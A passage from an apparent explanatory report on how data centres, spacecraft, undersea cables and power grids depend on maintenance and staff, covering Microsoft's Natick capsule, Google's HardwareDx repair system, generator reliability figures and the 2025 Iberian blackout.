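The team had expected a sealed capsule to be more reliable. In its 2020 account, Microsoft wrote that servers on land are damaged by corrosion from oxygen and humidity, changes in temperature, and people who knock components while replacing broken ones. After retrieving the capsule, the team thought the nitrogen and the absence of people were the main reasons for the result. DCD reports that Microsoft also credited the steady temperature outside the capsule.

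The experiment showed only that servers did better with all of these changes together, though that 2020 account describes the hypothesis as confirmed. Microsoft couldn't separate their effects because the land group differed from the capsule in air, humidity, temperature and contact with people. Doing so would have required more control groups, such as a nitrogen-filled room that technicians still entered and an ordinary room that they stayed out of.

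The team sent failed servers, cables and air samples for analysis, partly to find out whether gases released by cables and other equipment had changed the atmosphere inside the capsule. Kshetri (2026) writes in *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* that Microsoft is still studying the possible reasons for the result.

An abandoned data centre would benefit from having nobody around to bump into the servers. But it would still be full of ordinary air, and its temperature would depend on cooling machinery that needs maintenance. If nitrogen and steady temperatures account for most of Natick's advantage, an abandoned site would get very little of it.

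### After Natick

Microsoft did not build more capsules, despite their good reliability. In 2024 Noelle Walsh, the head of its data-centre operations, told DCD that the project "worked" but that the company was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Microsoft said separately that it would keep using Natick as a research platform, for example to study cooling servers in liquid.

Kshetri notes that Microsoft didn't say why it stopped. Outside analysts have suggested that it needed environmental permits and wanted to upgrade and replace equipment faster. All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers* argues that large AI systems need continuous work on the racks, which nobody can do under water. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* also describes servicing as an obstacle and mentions that people already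 complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid on land. These are outsiders' interpretations, but they are plausible given how often AI servers crash.

Chinese companies have put undersea data centres into commercial use. Highlander, a data-centre operator, placed modules about 35 metres underwater off the island of Hainan in 2023. A wind-powered centre in Shanghai launched in June 2025 and began full commercial operation in May 2026. Kshetri reports that the Shanghai centre cost $226 million and uses at least 30 per cent less electricity than a conventional one, but gives no failure counts for either site.

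Hainan's first modules have now been in place longer than Natick was, so a count of their failed servers would be very useful, especially with a control group. Both projects are commercial services whose operators can still intervene. They may have to raise an entire sealed module to repair one computer, so they have a good reason to leave failed computers in place.

### Spacecraft and undersea cables

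Some spacecraft have run for much longer without physical repair. NASA launched its two Voyager probes in 1977, and both were still sending data more than 45 years later, even though parts of them had failed. Voyager 2 lost its main radio receiver in 1978 and has relied on the backup ever since. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data because a memory chip in one of its computers had failed. Engineers on Earth found the damaged section of memory and moved the affected code elsewhere, and by June 2024 the probe's remaining instruments were returning usable data again.

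Nobody has touched either probe since launch, but people have operated both throughout. Operators run the large antennas that communicate with the probes, diagnose faults, write new software, and turn off heaters and instruments as the power supply weakens. The power supply, which converts heat from decaying plutonium into electricity, needs no fuel deliveries and has no moving parts. Its output declines slowly enough for the operators to plan years ahead.

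Remote operation can cause problems as well as fix them. In July 2023, controllers accidentally sent commands that pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. They regained contact about two weeks later by sending a correction at high power. If that had failed, the probe could still have recovered on its own in October, when its software was due to reset its orientation, as it does several times a year. Voyager 1's memory fault, by contrast, needed engineers to fix it.

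The Voyagers are famous partly because they lasted, so they are not a fair sample of spacecraft. Their computers are also tiny by modern standards and do roughly the same job as decades ago.

Undersea telecommunications cables are more like ordinary infrastructure. A long cable has sealed amplifiers, called repeaters, typically every 50 to 100 kilometres. Manufacturers usually design them to work on the seabed for 25 years without maintenance, and stations on shore power them through the cable. The repeaters seldom fail, but the cables between them have roughly 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of these, and repair ships haul up the damaged sections and splice in new ones.

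An abandoned cable network would have fewer accidents if fishing and shipping also stopped. But any cable that broke would stay broken, and the repeaters would stop working when the shore stations lost power.

### The upkeep of an orbital data centre

Large modern computing clusters would need far more maintenance than a space probe. Turyshev's planning model, introduced in the first section, estimates how much a one-megawatt cluster in orbit would need. The cluster has ten working nodes of 100 kilowatts each and one spare. Each working node holds 20 replaceable computing cartridges of 5 kilowatts each.

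Turyshev assumes a failure rate for each type of part, such as 0.12 a year for each of the 200 cartridges, or 24 cartridge failures a year. The total for all types is 70.2 random or life-limited interventions a year. Planned replacements add 323 to 349.

These are model assumptions, and Turyshev puts the uncertainty in the cartridge failure rate at a factor of two to four. The assumed rate is about half IBM's average crash rate for AI servers on land, though the assumed rate includes only faults that software cannot fix.

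The table gives the assumptions for some of the main parts. The last column estimates how many of the original parts would still work after ten years if nobody replaced any, based on the exponential formula and Turyshev's failure rates.

| Part | Number installed | Failures per year | Planned replacement | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cartridges | 200 | 24 | every 4 years | 30% |
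| Storage modules | 700 | 21 | every 5 years | 74% |
| Transceivers | 400 | 10 | every 6–7 years | 78% |
| Network switches | 40 | 3.2 | every 6–7 years | 45% |
| Power converters | 160 | 2.4 | every 10 years | 86% |
| Pumps | 40 | 1.6 | every 10 years | 67% |
| Batteries | 20 | 0.8 | every 6 years | 67% |

The effect of stopping the planned replacements would depend on the part. About 260 a year are for computing, storage and network equipment. Turyshev schedules these largely as upgrades, so without them the cluster would become outdated but could keep working.

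The other 63 to 84 planned replacements a year include batteries, pumps, valves and power converters. Skipping these might make little difference for several years, but failures would then rise as the parts wore out. The first set of parts would all be about the same age, so many could fail within a short period. Turyshev recommends staggering replacements to prevent this. The last column of the table does not account for wear, so it is probably too optimistic for pumps and batteries.

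If repairs stopped as well, about 110 of the 200 cartridges would be left after five years, assuming everything they share still worked. Turyshev considers a fail-in-place version of the cluster, with no physical servicing until operators replace the whole node. Turyshev judges this acceptable only while failures and the need for upgrades remain small. It still depends on somebody launching new nodes.

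Loss of resupply would take longer to have an effect, because the cluster carries spares. The model sets the stock at 21 cartridges to cover a six-month wait for deliveries. If deliveries stopped but the repair robots kept working, those spares would last about ten months at the expected rate of 24 failures a year. The robots would need parts too, since the model predicts 1.2 major robot failures a year.

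The reserve node has a similar limit. In one of Turyshev's examples, a failure removes a tenth of the cluster's capacity once every five years on average. If a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, the cluster loses an average of about 1 per cent of its capacity. A reserve node that takes over within a day cuts that loss to less than 0.01 per cent. But the cluster has only one reserve node, so after abandonment it could make up for only one such failure.

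A failure in shared equipment could end the cluster's useful life much sooner. A cartridge that loses its coolant heats up by about 0.4°C per second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute, so the hardware has to cut its power within seconds. Turyshev wants the cluster to survive for days without its main link to the ground, which would be long enough for a communications outage but not for abandonment. The cluster also needs propellant to hold its orbit and avoid collisions.

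### Built to be out of reach

The designers of all these systems knew that a technician could not just walk up to the equipment. Natick's team filled its capsule with nitrogen, sealed it and put it in cold water. The Voyagers have backup receivers and a power supply that needs no refuelling. Turyshev's cluster has spares, robots and a reserve node because its designer expected hundreds of jobs a year. Designers of ordinary data centres expect a crew to be on hand, so they can use equipment that needs regular attention. If the crew left, the building would have none of these provisions unless somebody had already installed them.

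All of these systems have also had support from a distance. Natick had a power grid, a network and a team of engineers, the Voyagers have ground stations and programmers, and cables have shore stations and repair ships. According to TechRadar, Spencer Fowers of Microsoft Research said that Natick ran well on a grid that most operators of land-based data centres would consider unreliable. This is evidence that servers can cope with an imperfect supply, but crews maintained the Orkney grid throughout the experiment. If that grid had failed for good, the capsule would have stopped with about 849 of its 855 servers still working.

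## Cooling, back-up power and technicians in a data centre

Natick's capsule needed little more than a working cable and cold seawater. An ordinary data centre needs a lot of machinery to deliver power to its servers and carry their heat outside. Much of this equipment responds to faults automatically, but people have to clean, test, refuel and reset it.

### From the grid to the chip, and from the chip to the air

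Transformers lower the high voltage of the incoming electricity, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among parts of the building. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over at once if the supply fails. Distribution units split the output among the racks, and power supplies inside each server convert it to the low voltages that chips use. Many sites have two separate power paths to each rack, so a server with two power cords keeps running if either path fails.

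Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. In an older room, fans blow air through the servers, and cooling units pass the warm air over coils of chilled water. In a dense AI rack, liquid coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. Pumps move the coolant to a heat exchanger, where it warms a second loop of water that releases the heat outdoors. This last step may use chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, or cooling towers, which evaporate water and so need a constant supply of it.

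The table lists the main equipment. The service intervals are typical industry practice and vary with the manufacturer and the site.

| Equipment | What happens automatically | Usual servicing | Effect of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and switchgear | Breakers disconnect faulty circuits | Yearly inspection, breaker tests every few years | Loose joints overheat, breakers stick |
| UPS batteries | Take over when the supply fails | Checks several times a year, replacement after roughly 4 to 12 years | Little or no charge in a power cut |
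| Diesel generators | Start and take the load | Test runs every few weeks, new oil and filters at least yearly | Generators fail to start, or soon stop |
| Coolant loops and pumps | A standby pump replaces a failed one | Filter and water checks every few months | Deposits block narrow channels, seals leak |
| Chillers and outdoor coolers | Output follows the heat load | Seasonal cleaning, yearly service | Dirty coils release less heat, chillers trip |
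| Room cooling units | Fan speed follows temperature | New air filters every few months | Airflow falls |

Neglecting the batteries and generators would do no visible harm at first, because the servers don't need them while the grid is working. An abandoned site could therefore run normally for months or years and then stop at the first power cut.

A large UPS may connect about 40 twelve-volt batteries in series, and the string works only if every battery does. If each battery has a 1 per cent chance of having failed unnoticed, the chance that the whole string works is 0.99^40, or 67 per cent. If the chance of failure rises to 3 per cent, only 30 per cent of strings would work. Sites install several strings in parallel for this reason, but batteries of the same age in the same warm room tend to wear out together.

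### Minutes of battery, then days of fuel

When grid power fails, the UPS batteries keep the servers running without a break, though they only need to do so briefly. In *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, a study of back-up power at US military bases, Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020) describe the UPS as covering outages that typically last less than 15 minutes.

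In the meantime, a controller starts the generators, usually in well under a minute, and a transfer switch connects them to the site. The chillers often have no battery supply, so they stop and may take several minutes to restart. In that case, a power cut briefly interrupts cooling even if every generator starts.

After that, the site depends on stored fuel. *Diesel generators*, a university textbook chapter, reports that more than 74 per cent of the back-up generators that data centres installed in 2024 ran on diesel, and puts their efficiency at 30 to 40 per cent. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, so it yields 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A site that draws 10 megawatts therefore burns between 60,000 and 80,000 litres a day, which would fill two or three road tankers. A 100-megawatt AI site would need ten times as much.

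Operators commonly store enough diesel to run their back-up generators for several hours to a few days, and rely on deliveries after that. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that only 65 per cent of operators included fuel supplies in their risk assessments, according to a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. It also warns that a grid failure can itself disrupt diesel deliveries.

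Once the tanks are empty, the generators stop and the batteries take over again for a few minutes before the servers lose power. Software can use those minutes to save its work and shut the servers down in order. It can also make the fuel last longer by turning some servers off early. Three days of fuel at full load would last about six days at half load if the site also stops the generators it no longer needs.

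Some sites instead use natural gas, which arrives by pipe rather than tanker. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, notes that these generators depend on gas pressure in the pipe, but finds that their overall risk differs little from that of diesel generators in most regions. Gas machines designed to run continuously also last longer between failures. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend assuming a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 2,300 running hours (about three months) for a large gas engine and 3,250 (about four and a half months) for a large gas turbine.

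Their figure for a solar installation with a single central inverter, the device that converts its output to alternating current, is much longer, at 13,500 hours, or about 18 months. Solar panels need no fuel, but they would have to charge batteries for the night. Marqusee and Stringer give only a rough figure for large lithium-ion batteries, of more than 10,000 hours. All of these figures assume good maintenance.

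### Generators that fail to start or stop running

A back-up generator may be out of service when the power cut begins. It may fail to start, or it may start and then break down. Marqusee and Stringer's figures allow for each of these, and *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability* gives the formula that combines them:

R(t) = A × (1 − p) × exp(−t/MTTF)

The chance that a generator is still supplying power after a given number of hours depends on whether it is available at the start, whether it starts and how long it runs before failing. Well-maintained diesel generators have a 99.5 per cent chance of being available and about a 0.94 per cent chance of failing to start, and they run for an average of about 1,100 hours before failing.

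Poorly maintained generators are much less reliable. In a study of 147 generators in Hong Kong, 1.65 per cent of attempted starts failed and the MTTF was 61 hours. The table gives the formula's results for both groups, assuming unlimited fuel and no repairs.

| Length of power cut | Well-maintained generator still running | Poorly maintained generator still running |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 97% | 81% |
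| 2 days | 94% | 45% |
| 1 week | 85% | 6% |
| 2 weeks | 73% | less than 1% |

The two groups differ by less than a factor of two in how often they fail to start, but by a factor of 18 in how long they run. A short monthly test could therefore miss most of the harm that poor maintenance does. The comparison probably overstates the effect of maintenance, since the generators came from different places and may have differed in age and design. But the Hong Kong generators had owners and at least some upkeep, which an abandoned generator would lack.

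Even the figures for well-maintained generators are uncertain. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a journal article, gives a generator an 80 per cent chance of running for two weeks. Marqusee and colleagues got the same result in 2020 from one set of maintenance logs, which gave a mean time to failure of 1,662 hours. Marqusee and Stringer later added data from PowerSecure, a company that runs a large fleet of standby generators, and the chance fell to 73 per cent. The 2020 estimate that 0.13 per cent of starts fail had weaker support, because the logs recorded the number of attempted starts for only 35 of the 239 generators.

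Another problem is that back-up generators rarely run for long. US air-pollution rules limit them to 200 hours a year outside emergencies, and most run less than that. An MTTF of 1,100 hours is mainly the sum of many short runs with servicing in between, so it doesn't account for wear during one long run. By 300 hours of continuous running, a generator would be due for an oil change, and an abandoned site would have nobody to do it.

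Sites rarely depend on a single generator. Suppose a data centre needs ten generators and has twelve, all well maintained, and that they share the load and fail independently. The chance that at least ten are still running is 94 per cent after three days, 72 per cent after a week and 32 per cent after two weeks. In normal operation a crew would repair the broken ones. Each repair takes 37 hours on average, including the wait for parts and people, according to Marqusee and colleagues. With twelve generators like those in Hong Kong, the chance that at least ten are still running is 58 per cent after 12 hours.

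If the grid failed soon after people left, the generators would probably run out of fuel before they broke down. If it failed a few years later, they might break down before emptying their tanks, or might not start at all. A diesel generator has a starter battery, which can go flat or wear out. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five reasons emergency generators fail when you need them* argues that such simple, overlooked items often matter more than adding capacity.

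### How quickly a rack overheats

A cooling failure may leave less time than a power failure, because a UPS keeps the servers producing heat. The time available depends on how much material can absorb that heat. If equipment with heat capacity C can warm by ΔT before it must shut down, and it produces heat at a rate P, then

t = C × ΔT / P

A one-tonne rack might have a heat capacity of about 500 kilojoules per degree and be able to warm by 25 degrees before reaching its temperature limit. Without cooling, an older rack that uses 10 kilowatts would warm that much in about 21 minutes, and an AI rack of the same weight that uses 120 kilowatts would do so in about 1 minute 45 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but for any two racks of equal weight, one that uses twelve times the power would warm by the same amount in one-twelfth of the time.

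The chips in the liquid-cooled rack may also overheat long before the rest of the rack warms up. In an air-cooled room, the server fans keep moving heat from the chips into the air, and the floor, walls and racks absorb some of it. If the coolant pumps stop, little besides the plate on top of a liquid-cooled chip can absorb its heat. A 1,000-watt chip under half a kilogram of copper would warm by about 5 degrees a second and use up the same margin in five seconds. Turyshev estimates about a minute for a cartridge in orbit that also loses its coolant, but there more material shares the heat.

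Chips protect themselves by slowing down as they get hotter and then switching off, which usually saves the hardware but stops the computation. Robb (2026) notes in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* that even a brief interruption in cooling can trigger this response in liquid-cooled GPU systems.

If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the pipes delays overheating. Some operators add tanks of chilled water to cover the minutes while the chillers restart. For a 10-megawatt site, ten minutes of cooling takes about 140 cubic metres of water if the water can warm by 10 degrees. The pumps also need battery power to circulate the stored water.

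After a longer failure, the outcome depends on whether the chillers can restart without help. Some faults lock a chiller out until somebody inspects and resets it. Spare chillers can cover for the first few losses. Software can also reduce the heat by running fewer servers, so a site that has lost half its cooling could still run about half its load.

Weather would probably determine when an abandoned site reached that point. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) notes that extreme heat puts more stress on cooling systems and raises demand for energy. Outdoor coils clogged with dust and pollen might release enough heat all winter but not on the first hot day, which might also be when the grid was most likely to fail.

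### Technicians and their work

A large data centre needs two mostly separate groups of workers. Electricians and mechanics look after the building's power and cooling. They walk the site looking for leaks and listening for worn bearings. They also change filters, test generators, receive fuel and switch equipment off safely before working on it. Other technicians work on the computers, mostly replacing parts, cleaning or reconnecting cables, and installing new machines. Outside contractors often service the chillers, generators and UPS units.

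Sensors do some of the inspection, but Xie and Li (2023) explain in *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* that it is expensive to fit enough fixed sensors and cameras to watch everything, and that somebody still has to go and confirm a fault. They also cite an estimate that regular preventive maintenance could avoid 30 to 40 per cent of the system timeouts that hardware failures cause.

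Operators seldom publish headcounts, but shift patterns set a minimum. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on site at all times takes more than four full-time workers, or about five once leave and training are counted. Having an electrician and a mechanic on every shift therefore takes about ten employees, not counting anyone who repairs servers.

Repair work grows with the number of machines. If each of IBM's AI servers used about 5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, one megawatt would run 200 of them, and about four would crash each month at IBM's average rate. The self-healing AI platform described in the second section generated about 50 repair tickets a day. If each ticket took two hours of manual work, technicians would have to work 12 or 13 eight-hour shifts a day to handle them all.

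Google has automated much of the diagnosis. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run for six months across more than 50 machine-learning clusters. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine out of service and runs stress tests on it, which can take many hours. If the machine fails, HardwareDx identifies which of the machine's more than 100 replaceable parts are probably faulty and prescribes a repair. A technician makes the repair and the tests run again. This repeats until the machine passes or, after too many rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

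Many repairs only require a technician to reseat a part, which means unplugging it and plugging it back in. The standard plan for a faulty processor is to reseat it, replace it if that doesn't work, and then replace the motherboard if the fault remains.

HardwareDx represents each machine as a graph whose nodes are parts and whose links are the physical connections between them. Test results and sensor readings are attached to the parts they came from, and a neural network estimates the chance that each part is faulty. The graph helps to separate faults that look alike. If two GPUs on the same internal connection are no longer detected, the connection is probably at fault. If they are on different connections, the fault is more likely to be in the GPUs or the board that holds them.

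To test HardwareDx, Google randomly assigned machines either to it or to the previous system, which used many hundreds of rules written by engineers. HardwareDx cut the average repair time by 18.3 per cent on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and by 16.1 per cent on one type of machine with Google's own chips, called TPUs. The H100 result comes from only 225 repairs and has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The TPU result is much more certain because it comes from 2,567 repairs. Automated diagnosis now covers 93.9 per cent of H100 cases and 82.8 per cent of TPU cases.

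The gains in repair time are modest partly because software handles only part of the repair process. Wen and colleagues write that machines wait even longer for a technician than they spend in testing. With no technicians, a machine that needed a physical repair would be tested and accurately diagnosed, but it would stay out of service.

Wen and colleagues report that when several GPUs went missing from a machine at once, HardwareDx recommended a software fix in 8.5 per cent of cases and physical work on the connections, the GPUs or their board in the rest. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 59 cases. Other faults, such as the slow PCIe links on IBM's cluster, are easier to fix remotely.

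Google also trained the system on about 264,000 histories of technicians' repairs to six kinds of machine, and on about 23,000 cases that experts had labelled. These figures can't be converted to a failure rate without dates or fleet sizes, but they show that physical repair is routine at this scale.

### Failures that staff cause and failures they prevent

Half of the operators in Uptime's 2025 survey reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. If outages occurred at a constant rate, each operator would have one about every 4.3 years. These outages all happened at sites with staff.

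Power caused 45 per cent of the most recent of these outages, compared with 54 per cent a year earlier. Only 96 respondents answered this question in 2025, so the fall may be partly chance. In a separate 2026 survey, 129 respondents who had suffered major power-related outages could each name up to three common causes. They most often named failures of the equipment that is supposed to protect the site when grid power is lost, with UPSs at 39 per cent, transfer switches at 34 per cent and generators at 28 per cent.

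People contribute to many of the failures. Donnellan and colleagues report that 92 per cent of respondents thought human error had played at least a minor part in their serious outages, most often because staff hadn't followed procedures. About three in ten called it a major contributor. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling-system maintenance shut down a chiller at a CyrusOne data centre and disrupted trading at the exchange operator CME for 11 hours. Earlier that year, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government site. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

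The 92 per cent is a share of the outages that happened and excludes any that staff prevented, so it doesn't show that data centres would be more reliable without people, although Natick's result seems to support that conclusion. Uptime's members also report abnormal incidents to its confidential database. Most of these incidents never became outages, and many were near misses. The database doesn't show how often staff prevented an outage, but somebody at each site had the chance to step in.

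"Human error" also includes work that people failed to do. Respondents blamed some outages on having too few staff, or on doing preventive maintenance at the wrong intervals. Both problems would be worse at an abandoned site, which would have no staff and no maintenance.

A rough comparison suggests that the loss of maintenance would eventually cause more failures than the absence of human error would prevent. In Uptime's past data, human error played some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages. If removing people prevented all of these and changed nothing else, major outages would become three to five times rarer. Poor maintenance was associated with an eighteenfold increase in the rate at which running generators failed. These figures measure different things, and generators may be unusually sensitive to neglect. The benefit of removing people would also come at once, while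 the harm would build up as filters clogged, batteries aged and broken parts went unrepaired. An abandoned data centre might well have fewer failures than usual in its first few weeks, if the grid kept supplying it.

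## Power stations and grid control in the first days without staff

A typical grid would probably fail between several hours and a few days after staff left, cutting off an abandoned data centre's outside power. Many power stations could run for longer on their own, but most shut down when the grid around them collapses.

### Supply and demand, second by second

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Conventional power stations have heavy generators that turn in step with this frequency. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

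df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall in power and S is the combined capacity of the running generators. The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity. *Iberian Electricity Network Blackout*, a page from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, puts H at 5 to 6 seconds traditionally and under 2 in Spain, where solar panels and wind turbines have replaced many spinning generators.

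Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 30 gigawatts of generators running and loses 1 gigawatt of generation. If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall to 49 hertz in 6 seconds with an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds, or in 2.4 seconds with an H of 2 seconds.

People can't react that quickly, so automatic controls respond instead. Within seconds, governors stop the fall in frequency by letting more steam, water or gas into the turbines. A central computer then signals selected stations to bring the frequency back to normal over several minutes. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect customers in steps, a process called load shedding. In Spain, the relays disconnect the pumps at pumped-storage stations at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz and start disconnecting other customers at 49, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical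 System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). None of this needs staff, provided the running stations have spare capacity.

The automatic steps don't cover every situation. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) explains that relays would have started disconnecting power stations after nine minutes. The first automatic load-shedding step in Texas is at 59.3 hertz, just below the lowest frequency the grid reached, so operators had to order the power cuts that raised it again. With nobody in the control room, the frequency could have stayed too high to trigger load shedding but too low for the power stations to keep running.

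Voltage also has to stay within limits at every substation. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid's equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce a surplus of reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb the surplus automatically. Large coils called shunt reactors can also absorb it, but in Spain operators switch these by hand from a control room.

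### What operators still decide

Grid operators choose which stations should run the next day, start slow ones hours ahead, switch lines in and out, and agree power exchanges with neighbouring grids. Software proposes many of these decisions and sends many of the instructions, but operators usually have to approve the plan, and each day-ahead plan covers only one day.

After each failure, operators also restore the grid's safety margin. They normally run a grid so that it can lose any one large component without overloading the rest, a standard known as N-1. When a station trips, the governors use up some of the reserve, and operators then start other stations to restore it. The pair of pumps in the first section worked the same way, and lasted a long time because failed pumps were repaired quickly.

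Suppose a grid has 100 generating units of 500 megawatts each, and each unit trips once every 50 days on average. That makes about two trips a day. A reserve of 2,000 megawatts covers the loss of four units, so if nobody replaces lost units, the fifth trip causes a shortage after about two and a half days on average. If operators bring in a replacement within two hours of each trip, the chance that five losses are outstanding at any moment is about one in a million. These figures are invented. A shortage would not necessarily cause a collapse, because load shedding could keep a smaller grid running.

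Daily changes in demand could cause trouble sooner. If people left at midday, the stations running then might not be enough for the evening. This depends on how much electricity an abandoned region would use. Factories and offices would gradually stop, while refrigerators, heating and air conditioning would continue. Low demand is also a problem because it leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* says that operators often disconnect lines in spring for this reason.

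Staffing during the 2020 pandemic gives some idea of how many people managers thought a grid needed. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 staff at New York State's grid operator lived at work that spring to avoid infection. They worked 12-hour shifts at two control centres, with seven on duty at a time, for a grid that serves nearly 20 million people (Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*). The 37 staff amounted to about five people per post, the same ratio as for data centre technicians.

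Those seven people directed a much larger workforce. The American Public Power Association reported that the New York Power Authority, which owns power stations and lines in the state, was housing another 82 control-room operators on site. Power Magazine reported that some of them worked at two large hydroelectric dams and a pumped-storage station. The US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI (2020), found that power stations also treated maintenance, chemistry, fuel-handling and engineering staff as essential, though some kept only a minimum number of each.

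Grid operators were reluctant to go below their minimum staffing. NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021), a set of lessons from the body that sets North American reliability standards, describes companies moving tasks that needed no licence out of the control room. As a last resort, PJM's *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus* suggested a separate control room where infected dispatchers without symptoms could keep working. These measures show what cautious managers wanted for a grid that had to stay reliable. Nobody tested whether it could run for a day with two people or none, and repair crews remained available throughout.

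### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' page on the official investigation, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The grid was fully staffed, and operators had spent half an hour responding to warning signs.

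On the sunny spring day of the Iberian blackout, solar was producing about 21 gigawatts out of a total of 36.5 before the power failed, according to EPRI (2025). Operators had enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 2 gigawatts, the output of two nuclear units.

Starting at 12:03, voltages and power flows oscillated for almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica thinks the likely cause was a control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz province. Oscillations can grow until parts of a grid disconnect, so operators connected more lines, cut exports to France and set a direct-current link to send France a fixed 1,000 megawatts. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, and operators took more of the same measures.

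The measures stopped the oscillations but reduced the power on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators began reconnecting shunt reactors at 12:22. They also asked a gas-fired station in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the investigation's findings, concludes that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time.

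| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips in Granada, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
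| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses |

The trips spread because each one raised the voltage for the plants that remained. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. It also stopped sending active power along the lines, which made the lines produce more reactive power. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main network and required plants to withstand 440 for at least an hour, which left little room between the highest permitted voltage and one at which a plant could disconnect. Some plants tripped at lower voltages. The main network was at only about 418 kilovolts when the Granada transformer tripped, and Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer's settings had not adjusted quickly enough to keep the voltage safe on its other side.

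Load shedding then worked as designed but probably made matters worse, because disconnecting customers lightened the load on the lines again. Spain also kept exporting 1,000 megawatts to France until the last moments, despite its own severe shortage, because operators had fixed exports at that level half an hour earlier to deal with a different problem. In an abandoned grid, every setting would eventually become outdated in this way.

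Investigators disagree about who was most at fault. Red Eléctrica, a party to the dispute, blames conventional stations that absorbed too little reactive power and plants that tripped too early. The Spanish government agrees but adds that Red Eléctrica had not replaced a station that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), Red Eléctrica replaced the station overnight, then decided that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. The official European panel found no single cause.

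On either account, decisions made hours before the blackout mattered more than anything people could do during those 27 seconds. No one would make those decisions on an unattended grid. But we can't estimate from one blackout how often such a grid would fail, and some of the operators' actions that day contributed to the rise in voltage. Without those actions, the voltage might have stayed lower, or the oscillations might have grown and split the grid anyway.

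### Restarting a dead grid

Black start means restarting power stations and a grid after a total loss of supply. It is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. A few stations have batteries, small generators or enough water pressure to start alone. Operators use these stations to energise a line, connect a block of customers and then supply another station. Each block's demand has to match the power available, or the restarted section trips again. Finally, operators synchronise the separate sections and join them.

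Spain had help from its neighbours. A line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the blackout, and the connection with Morocco followed at 13:04, according to UPV. Portugal began with two stations that could start without power from the grid. These were the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant and Castelo de Bode, according to Enlit, an energy trade publication. Spain could send power to Portugal from 18:36.

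By 10 pm, 421 of Spain's 680 substations were working and operators could meet 43 per cent of expected demand, according to press reports collected in Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that every substation on the main network was live by 4 am and that 99.95 per cent of demand was being met by 7 am. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reported that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

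The Spanish government describes several problems that would have been much harder to overcome without people. Some stations that were supposed to start on their own could not run stably until power arrived from elsewhere. Several distribution companies couldn't operate some substations remotely even after power returned to them, so crews had to drive there. Communication failures delayed work between control centres and crews. A faulty circuit breaker kept one line to Portugal out of service for five hours. Another line was under maintenance when the blackout began, and workers had to finish or clear the site before the line could be used.

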